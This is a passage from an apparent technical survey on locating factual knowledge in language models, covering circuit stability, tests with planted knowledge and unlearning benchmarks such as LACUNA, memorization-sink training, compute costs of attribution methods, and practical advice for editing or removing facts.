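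A circuit can also change because the model uses different components for different inputs. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) tested gemma-2-2b on 64 kinds of addition problem, which differed in how many digits, from one to eight, each number had. It ranked the edges by importance for each kind and measured the correlation between the rankings, which *Navigating by Old Maps* later used as its measure of stability. When a correlation of 0.4 was enough to link two kinds of problem, all 64 formed one family. At 0.6, they split into roughly five families, which separated problems with a longer first number from those with a longer second number.

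The model's accuracy showed a similar split. Swapping the two numbers doesn't change the sum, but it sometimes changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. Sun found a similar effect in phi-1.5, where adding redundant parentheses to logical expressions that contained only "not" changed the circuit and lowered accuracy by 40%.

Instability therefore means different things depending on how a researcher splits the prompts. If random halves of one set give different circuits, the estimate is noisy and needs more prompts. If the circuits agree within each kind of prompt but differ between kinds, the model may have several mechanisms, and averaging them would describe each one poorly.

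The prompt format can matter even with random splits. Sun divided a set of statements about sports into five random parts and asked two models whether each statement was plausible. For example, "Santi Cazorla scored a touchdown" is implausible because Cazorla is a soccer player. The circuits found on the five parts agreed significantly better when the prompts made the models reason step by step than when the prompts gave only worked examples.

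### Planting the answer

A list of components can pass all these checks even if those components don't store the knowledge. An attention head that only carries "Seattle" to the end of the prompt could matter more than random heads, matter for every wording and appear in every sample. To test whether a method finds where knowledge is stored, a researcher needs a case where the location is already known.

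*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) points out that it is circular to check one attribution method against another, such as causal tracing against integrated gradients. The comparison shows how well the two methods agree, but neither has been checked against anything independent. For example, two methods that both use plain gradients may agree because both miss a saturated neuron. If two methods disagree, the comparison doesn't show which one is wrong.

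Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the location before the model learns the information. For their injection test, Chang and colleagues used 156 sentences defining things that became known in 2021, such as a new coronavirus variant, which the models couldn't have seen in training. For each sentence, they started with a fresh copy of the model, picked a small share of the MLP value vectors at random, and trained only those until the model had memorized the sentence. They then tested whether each localization method could identify the corresponding neurons.

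The table shows the share of planted neurons that each method found when the researchers used 0.1% of the value vectors. Each method selected the same percentage of neurons, so the figures are also the share of selected neurons that were correct.

| Method | GPT-2 XL | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 47.5% | 46.4% |
| Slimming | 35.4% | 48.5% |
| Zero-Out | 14.3% | not run |
| Integrated gradients | 13.8% | 29.3% |
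| Activation size | 7.5% | 34.0% |
| Chance | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The best methods found about half of the planted neurons, and integrated gradients, the basis of the Knowledge Neurons method, found between a seventh and a third. The learned masks did best on both the injection test and the deletion test. The two tests agree only roughly on how the five methods rank, though Chang and colleagues call the rankings consistent. In Pythia-6.9B, activation size found more of the planted neurons than integrated gradients did but performed worse on the deletion test.

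The figures may understate how well the methods work, because the model may not need every vector that the researchers trained. When they spread each sentence over 1% of the vectors instead of 0.1%, Hard Concrete's score in GPT-2 XL fell to 29.7%, possibly because the method missed vectors that contributed little or nothing.

### Do removal methods change the planted weights?

Boglioni and colleagues built LACUNA, released in July 2026, to test whether unlearning methods that stop a model from revealing personal data change the weights that store that data. They used 1,200 invented people, with details such as email addresses and phone numbers, and two OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

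They planted the data in four steps:

1. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own 5% of the weights. They picked these weights one by one at random from most of the model, leaving out the input embeddings, the normalization layers and the last two blocks.
2. They continued training the models on a mixture of ordinary text and text about the invented people. Ordinary text could change any weight. Text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group.
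3. They trained the last two blocks to answer questions, using 150 of the people.
4. They kept people whose data the model had memorized, then placed three groups in the forget set and three in the retain set.

Training 5% of the weights was about the minimum that worked, since neither model memorized enough with 1% or 2%. General ability stayed close to that of the original models.

The researchers then ran AlphaEdit, MemFlex and SimNPO, a variant of negative preference optimization. MemFlex trains only selected parts of the model, while SimNPO trains all of it. For comparison, the researchers added OracleGrad, which is given the planted location. It raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set, updating only the forget groups' weights.

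To measure precision, they gave every weight a score $s$ for how strongly the removal method had changed it, then computed the area under the ROC curve (AUC). With $i$ for a random weight inside the planted location and $j$ for a random weight outside it,

$$\mathrm{AUC} = P(s_i > s_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_i = s_j)$$

An AUC of 1 means every planted weight scores higher than every other weight, and 0.5 is expected if the changes are unrelated to the location. The researchers tried several ways of scoring the change, including whether it reversed what the weight had learned, and reported the highest AUC for each method.

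The table gives the results for email addresses. The last two columns show the share of answer tokens that the 1B model still got right.

| Method | AUC, 1B | AUC, 7B | Forget set, 1B | Retain set, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 0.500 | 63.2% | 58.8% |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 0.500 | 36.8% | 98.0% |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 0.512 | 17.7% | 100% |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 0.911 | 1.6% | 100% |

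None of the three existing methods concentrated its changes on the planted weights. Yet SimNPO removed most of the answers, and in the 7B model MemFlex lowered the forget score to 1.6%, the same as OracleGrad. SimNPO also did more general damage than OracleGrad, lowering the 7B model's MMLU accuracy by 28.8 points, compared with 1.5 for OracleGrad.

Rewording the questions hardly changed the forget scores. SimNPO's, for example, went from 17.7% to 18.0%. The methods did differ under a resurfacing attack, in which the researchers trained each model to answer questions about a different group of invented people. They then asked about the 100 people in the forget set, with 200 attempts, and counted how many had their data revealed at least once. A large share of the email addresses came back after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, a smaller share after SimNPO, and the smallest after OracleGrad. AlphaEdit's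 result is partly because it failed to remove the answers in the first place.

Knowing the location didn't always give an advantage. For phone numbers and driver's license numbers, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as OracleGrad did. With MemFlex, the 7B model revealed no phone numbers, even though MemFlex's AUC was 0.500.

The results support only a limited criticism of existing localization methods, because the planted weights are individual numbers scattered over the model, whereas most methods name neurons, heads or layers. AlphaEdit changes whole matrices in a few layers and cannot pick out scattered weights within them. A method that could reach only a tenth of the planted weights would score at most 0.55, even if it found all of those and changed nothing else. To allow for this, Boglioni and colleagues also measured the precision of AlphaEdit and MemFlex within the parts each could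 edit, but precision was no better. In early trials they planted data in whole heads and neurons, and the models memorized it about equally well. A test built that way would be fairer to methods that name such components.

LACUNA also scores the changes that removal methods make, not the rankings that localization methods produce. A method could find the right components and then change the wrong weights within them. The researchers took AlphaEdit's layers, 4 to 8, from earlier work and didn't run causal tracing on these models, so the score of 0.500 doesn't show that tracing would have identified the wrong place.

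OracleGrad's high AUC is expected because it could change only the planted location. Its resistance to resurfacing is more interesting, but Boglioni and colleagues don't report the first check in this section, which would be to run OracleGrad on a random set of weights of the same size. The advantage could therefore come partly from the training objective or from changing fewer weights. Lee and colleagues compared right and wrong planted locations and found no significant difference in forgetting, but they didn't test resurfacing. Combining the two experiments would show whether the location itself makes removal last.

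### Looking for what remains in the weights

Nobody knows the true location of knowledge a model gained in ordinary training, but a researcher can still check whether recognizable traces of it remain after unlearning. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for weight vectors that stand for a specific concept. They used vocabulary projection to find candidates, which were vectors that promoted many words connected with one topic. They collected hundreds of these concept vectors in two open models and checked what happened to them during unlearning.

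Existing unlearning methods barely changed the vectors and mostly suppressed their use while the model was running. Damaging the vectors directly removed the associated knowledge and made the model less vulnerable to attacks that try to recover it.

Vocabulary projection is also a localization method, so the objection about circularity applies to the choice of vectors. Directly damaging the vectors shows that the model needed them, which answers much of this objection. The test is still better at detecting failure than at confirming success. An intact concept vector is a good reason to suspect that the knowledge is still there, but a damaged one doesn't rule out copies that vocabulary projection can't read.

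### Choosing the location during training

Developers who expect to remove data later can also decide where the model will store it. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) first show why memorized text is hard to locate after training. They trained small models on children's stories, repeating 100 of the stories 128 times so that the models memorized those. In a second version, they attached strings of random tokens to the repeated stories. Deleting neurons chosen by integrated gradients removed the random strings very effectively but worked poorly on the ordinary stories. The researchers argue that a model memorizes ordinary text with the same features it uses for language in general.

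A method that can find and remove license numbers planted as a test may do worse on ordinary text, because a license number is more like a random string than a story.

The obvious way to control where a model stores repeated texts is to let those texts change one set of neurons and all other texts change the rest. When the researchers tried this, the model learned general language more slowly, because most of its neurons never learned from the repeated texts. Deleting the neurons reserved for those texts also made the model worse at predicting new stories, because the two sets had adapted to each other despite learning from different texts.

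Their alternative keeps 70% of the MLP neurons active for every text and reserves the other 30% as a pool. Each text has an identifier that switches on a fixed part of the pool, so the same neurons are active whenever the text is repeated. Training on other texts tends to erase the details of a single text from the shared neurons. It interferes less with the text's own pool neurons, so the details build up there. After training, the researchers delete the whole pool.

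In the small model, this raised the loss on the repeated stories from almost zero to about 66% of its level in a model that had not memorized them. The small model still predicted new stories about as well as a model trained in the ordinary way. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained mostly on web text, the method closed at least half of the gap in loss between memorized and new stories. It still worked when up to 10% of repetitions had wrong identifiers, but worked much less well at 50%.

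Deleting the whole pool removes everything in it, so the method can't target one text. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) addressed this in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* by giving each source its own combination of neurons. They trained a model with 1 billion parameters on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. Each MLP layer had 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000, and an article's title determined which 100 pool neurons it used. Two articles have only about one pool neuron per layer in common on average. But about 75,000 articles use each pool neuron, so an article's location is its combination of neurons rather than any single one.

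To remove an article, the researchers switched on the most similar article's combination in place of its own. The model lost most of the facts that only the removed article had supplied, while facts that also appeared elsewhere were largely unaffected. The results closely matched those of a model trained without the article. Two ordinary unlearning methods damaged related facts from other articles about as quickly as they removed the target.

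When the researchers removed the *Harry Potter* books from a model trained in this way, an attacker could not easily restore the content through further training, whereas the same attack reversed ordinary unlearning in fewer than ten steps. The model did as well as a standard transformer on general language tests.

This approach needs sources to be labeled before training, so it can't help with existing models. Switching off a combination also leaves the weights in place, so anyone who has them and knows the article's title could switch it on again. Setting the article's neurons to zero would prevent that, but each neuron is also used for thousands of other articles. Removing a source also doesn't necessarily remove the facts in it. Many Wikipedia articles mention the Space Needle's location, so the model would probably still answer "Seattle" after the article about the tower was deleted.

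## What each method costs and how to choose

We compare the methods by the compute each needs to locate one fact, using a 10-token prompt and a model the size of LLaMA3-8B, which has 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads and 14,336 MLP neurons. We measure compute in forward passes. In one forward pass, the model processes the prompt once. A backward pass, which computes gradients, takes about as much compute as two forward passes.

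### Counting passes

In this table, F stands for a forward pass and B for a backward pass.

| Method | Calculation | Total, in forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 1F + 1B | 3 |
| Attribution patching, or EAP for edges | 2F + 1B | 4 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs, 5 steps | 2F + 5 × (F + B) | 17 |
| Integrated gradients, all neurons scaled together, 20 steps | 20 × (F + B) | 60 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations, 5 steps | 2F + 5 × 32 × (F + B) | 482 |
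| Integrated gradients, one layer scaled at a time, 20 steps | 32 × 20 × (F + B) | 1,920 |
| Edge Pruning, 1,000 training steps on one prompt pair | 2F + 1,000 × (F + B) | 3,002 |
| Causal tracing, 10 draws of noise | 1F + 10 × (1 + 32 × 10)F | 3,211 |
| ACDC | About 1F per edge | 1.6 million |

The 1,000 steps for Edge Pruning are only an illustration, and training on batches of 32 pairs would multiply the computation by 32. Scaling each of the 458,752 neurons separately with integrated gradients would give the same answer as zeroing them one by one, but take 60 times as much computation.

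To count the edges for ACDC, number the layers $\ell$ from 0 to 31. A head in layer $\ell$ can read from the embeddings and from the 33 heads and MLPs in each earlier layer, which makes $1 + 33\ell$ senders. If every head has separate query, key and value inputs, a layer has 96 head inputs. Its MLP can also read from the 32 heads in the same layer, and the output reads from all 1,057 earlier nodes. The total is

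$$96\sum_{\ell=0}^{31}(1+33\ell) + \sum_{\ell=0}^{31}(33+33\ell) + 1{,}057 = 1{,}592{,}881$$

The same calculation gives the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small.

Mueller and colleagues describe the same pattern in general terms. The number of passes is constant for EAP, grows with the number of steps when EAP-IG blends inputs, and grows with the number of steps times the number of layers when it blends activations. They used five steps. The conference version of the survey by Zhang and colleagues gives 50 as an example, which would raise the number of passes for blending inputs from 17 to 152.

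Two methods that need the same number of passes can take different amounts of time. The runs in causal tracing are independent, so a graphics card can process many of them together. ACDC's edge tests can't be grouped this way, because each edge must be kept or removed before the next is tested.

### What makes the cost grow

Causal tracing needs more compute on longer prompts because there are more states to restore and each pass takes longer. Going from 10 tokens to 100 multiplies the compute by about 100, compared with only about 10 for EAP.

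Doubling the number of layers in a model doubles both the number of states to restore and the computation per pass, so tracing takes about four times as much computation. The number of edges grows even faster. The example model has about 7 times as many heads and MLPs as GPT-2 small, but 49 times as many edges.

The compute most methods need grows in proportion to the number of facts. Scoring 1,000 facts separately takes 4,000 forward passes with attribution patching and 3.2 million with causal tracing. Edge Pruning is an exception because it learns one mask for a whole dataset. In Bhaskar and colleagues' comparison, using 500 times as many examples hardly changed Edge Pruning's running time but increased EAP's from seconds to hours.

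### Memory and the covariance matrix

LLaMA3-8B has about 8 billion weights, which take up 16 GB of memory at two bytes each. Causal tracing adds only 2.6 MB for all 320 clean states. EAP compares the outputs of 1,057 senders at every token, which takes about 87 MB for each version of a 10-token prompt and would take 8.7 GB for a 1,000-token prompt. Methods that score individual weights, such as WAGLE, need a gradient for every weight, which takes another 16 GB.

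Training needs much more memory. AdamW keeps two running averages for each weight it trains. If each average uses four bytes and the gradient uses two, training all the weights takes at least 96 GB, more than a single A100 graphics card has. Chen and colleagues used 16 A100s for the experiments in *Navigating by Old Maps*.

Closed-form edits need a covariance matrix for each edited layer. For a layer with 14,336 neurons, the matrix has about 206 million entries and takes up 0.8 GB at four bytes each. In *CircuitKIT*, a software library for finding and using circuits, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) recommend estimating the matrix from about 100,000 samples of text, as was done for ROME and MEMIT. If each token supplies one sample, this takes as much text as 10,000 of the ten-token prompts. The library saves the matrix for later edits, so a user computes it only once for each model and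 layer. The search for a new value takes at most 20 gradient steps, equivalent to 60 forward passes for each prompt in the batch. For a single correction in a new model, estimating the covariance matrix can therefore take far more computation than the edit itself.

### Published run times

Seth and colleagues timed six methods on the task with John and Mary in GPT-2 small. The times include evaluating the result. The third column shows how much of the behaviour remained when the researchers set everything outside the circuit to zero, where 1 is full recovery. The last column compares each method's 15 highest-scoring components with 15 attention heads that earlier researchers had identified by hand.

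| Method | Time | Behaviour preserved | Known heads found |
|---|---|---|---|
| CD-T | 25 seconds | 1.00 | 0 |
| IBCircuit | 63 seconds | 0.71 | 5 |
| EAP | 66 seconds | 0.88 | 9 |
| EAP-IG | 87 seconds | 0.70 | 9 |
| EAP-GP | 140 seconds | 0.22 | 10 |
| ACDC | 55 minutes | 0.04 | 2 |

CD-T splits each activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part and tracks both through the model, without computing gradients. Like Edge Pruning, IBCircuit learns a mask, but it doesn't require corrupted prompts. EAP-GP is a version of EAP-IG that adapts the path between the clean and corrupted prompts to the model.

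More computation didn't produce a better circuit in this test, but the test covered only one task and one random seed. ACDC scored poorly partly because the protocol forced its set of edges into a fixed number of components. The timings also don't transfer well between studies. Bhaskar and colleagues needed 5.2 hours to run ACDC on the same model and task, with slightly fewer examples.

If ACDC tested every edge in GPT-2 small in its 55 minutes, it took about a tenth of a second per edge. At that speed, testing every edge in the example model would take 45 hours. But each pass would take much longer because the example model has more than 60 times as many weights.

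### The families side by side

| | Gradient | Intervention | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finest unit | A single weight | A single neuron, though usually a head or layer at one token | A connection between two components |
| Claim supported | The output is sensitive to this part, near its current value or along a path from a baseline | The model needs this activation, or restoring it is enough, under the tested conditions | These connections together reproduce the behaviour |
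| Main source of instability | The wording of the prompt and the baseline | The replacement value and backup components | The sample of prompts, the replacement value and the cutoff for including edges |
| Cost for one fact, in forward passes | 3 to 1,920 | About 3,200 for every layer and token; 459,000 for every neuron at one token | 4 with gradient estimates; thousands with learned masks; up to 1.6 million with ACDC |

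Zhang and colleagues rate their six families of methods in the April 2026 version of their survey:

| Method | Causal strength | Cost | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation or weight size | Correlational | Low | A large value may not be necessary for the output |
| Vocabulary projection | Correlational | Low | Internal vectors may not line up with the output vocabulary |
| Probing | Weak | Medium | The model may not use information that a probe can read |
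| Gradients | Moderate | Medium | They are local estimates and can fail basic checks |
| Interventions | Strong | High | They are expensive and can create artifacts |
| Circuit discovery | Strong | High | The result depends on the setup and the contrasting prompts |

The counts match these ratings for gradients and interventions, but not for circuits. A single rating of "high" covers both EAP, which takes 4 forward passes, and ACDC, which may take 1.6 million. The rating of "strong" is also too high for an EAP ranking on its own, since the ranking consists of gradient estimates. Running the selected circuit in isolation strengthens the evidence. The survey recommends this kind of check in its text and treats the scores as proposals.

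Interventions also don't always merit the survey's rating as definitive evidence that a component drives the output. A single test can miss a component that has a backup, and noise can disrupt the mechanism under study.

The conference version adds that detailed causal localization requires too much compute to be practical in models with more than 100 billion parameters. This is true for neurons and edges, but tracing whole layers remains possible and would take about 10,000 forward passes with 100 layers and 10 tokens.

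### Correcting one wrong fact

Suppose a model places the Space Needle in Portland. Before changing any weights, it makes sense to ask the question in several wordings and project the residual stream onto the vocabulary at each layer. If "Seattle" ranks highly in the middle layers but "Portland" ranks above it in later ones, the model has the right answer available but fails to select it, as with Malaysia's currency, and rewriting the stored fact may be the wrong repair.

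If "Seattle" doesn't appear, a closed-form edit at the subject's last token is the best option, since the fact has a clear subject and a short answer. Tracing this fact to choose the layer isn't worth 3,211 forward passes, because Hase and Bansal found that such traces hardly predict where an edit will succeed.

A layer sweep directly tests which layer is best to edit. The researcher edits a few dozen other facts at different layers and keeps the layer where edits carry over to paraphrases and do the least damage to facts about similar subjects. ROME's reported speed on GPT-2 XL is two seconds per edit, so testing 50 facts at each of the model's 48 layers would take 80 minutes. The sweep also needs a covariance matrix for every layer tested, which comes to 26 GB for all 32 layers of the example model. Testing every fourth layer cuts both the time and the total matrix size to a quarter. Researchers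 can skip the sweep if their model has well-tested published settings.

For the final check, Zhang and colleagues propose measuring whether the edit succeeds, whether unrelated knowledge stays the same, and whether the model still writes fluently. Other facts about the Space Needle are also worth testing, since the edit changes how the model represents the building.

Tracing becomes useful if the edit fails at every layer, because the model may rely on an unexpected token, as it did on "Windows" in "Windows Media Player". A trace restricted to the three tokens of "Space Needle" takes 1 + 10 × (1 + 3 × 32) = 971 forward passes.

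### Removing a body of knowledge

Closed-form edits are poorly suited to removing knowledge of a subject such as hazardous biology, which can't easily be reduced to a list of short facts. Causal tracing has the same problem, and it would take 3.2 million forward passes on 1,000 texts as short as the example prompt. Gradient scores for individual weights need one forward and one backward pass per text. For 1,000 texts to forget and 1,000 to retain, that is equivalent to 6,000 forward passes, counting each backward pass as two.

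Even so, the first step should be to train all the weights with a broad retain set, and to train a random subset of the weights for comparison. Located components had little or no advantage over random ones in the unlearning experiments by Chen and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues.

The circuits for factual knowledge also weren't small. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen and colleagues report how much of Mistral-7B belonged to the circuit for each task:

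| Task | Share of attention matrices | Share of MLP matrices |
|---|---|---|
| Facts (FEVER) | 34% | 41% |
| Facts (zsRE) | 37% | 56% |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 75% | 6% |
| Reversing a list | 64% | 9% |

If the located components include half the MLP matrices, freezing the rest protects little. Locating components before training is even less useful for skills such as continuing a sequence, because attention circuits tend to change more during training.

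One good reason to train only part of a model is that it saves memory, even if the knowledge turns out to be stored elsewhere. Training only the MLPs in layers 2 to 8 of LLaMA3-8B takes about 28 GB, excluding activations, compared with 96 GB for training all the weights.

The other is resistance to rewording, where Guo and colleagues had good results with the same lookup MLPs. Their evidence on resistance to retraining was weaker, so anyone worried about attackers should retrain the edited model on part of the forgotten material and check whether the rest comes back.

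### Explaining how a fact is recalled

If the goal is to learn how the model gets from "Space Needle" to "Seattle", the location is part of the answer, so neither a layer sweep nor full fine-tuning can substitute for locating the knowledge. The usual approach is to screen components with gradients, confirm the most promising ones by intervention, and build a circuit only if the route between them matters. Zhang and colleagues recommend pairing gradient rankings with interventions in the same way.

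The example model has 1,056 heads and MLPs, which produce 10,560 outputs over the 10 tokens. Testing each output against a matched prompt, by both noising and denoising, would take 21,120 forward passes.

Screening greatly reduces the compute needed. Attribution patching estimates the noising effects with the equivalent of 4 forward passes. A second backward pass, on the corrupted prompt, estimates the denoising effects and brings the total to 6. Chen and colleagues use the same pair of estimates for edges. If the researcher then patches the 50 highest-ranked outputs in both directions, the total is 106. It is worth using some of the saved compute to patch random groups of low-ranked components, since the gradient estimates may have ranked an important component too low.

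Patching is enough for many questions, such as whether the model retrieves the city at "le" or at "of". A circuit is necessary to determine whether a particular head at "of" reads what an MLP wrote at "le".

EAP-IG with blended inputs is a good starting point for finding the circuit. On 100 prompt pairs, it takes 1,700 forward passes, and the scores for all edges on all pairs take up about 640 MB. Saving these scores makes it possible to test stability by averaging over different subsets of the pairs, without running the model again. Edge Pruning needs another training run for each new subset, so it makes more sense as a second step, when the EAP-IG circuit is too large or doesn't reproduce the answer.

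If no suitable matched prompt exists, IBCircuit and CD-T can work from the original prompts alone. But a good score for preserving the model's behaviour isn't enough to accept the circuit they find. In the test by Seth and colleagues, CD-T's circuit had a perfect score, yet none of the known heads were among its 15 highest-scoring components. A researcher who gets this result should patch the components where the new circuit differs from the known one before deciding which describes the model.
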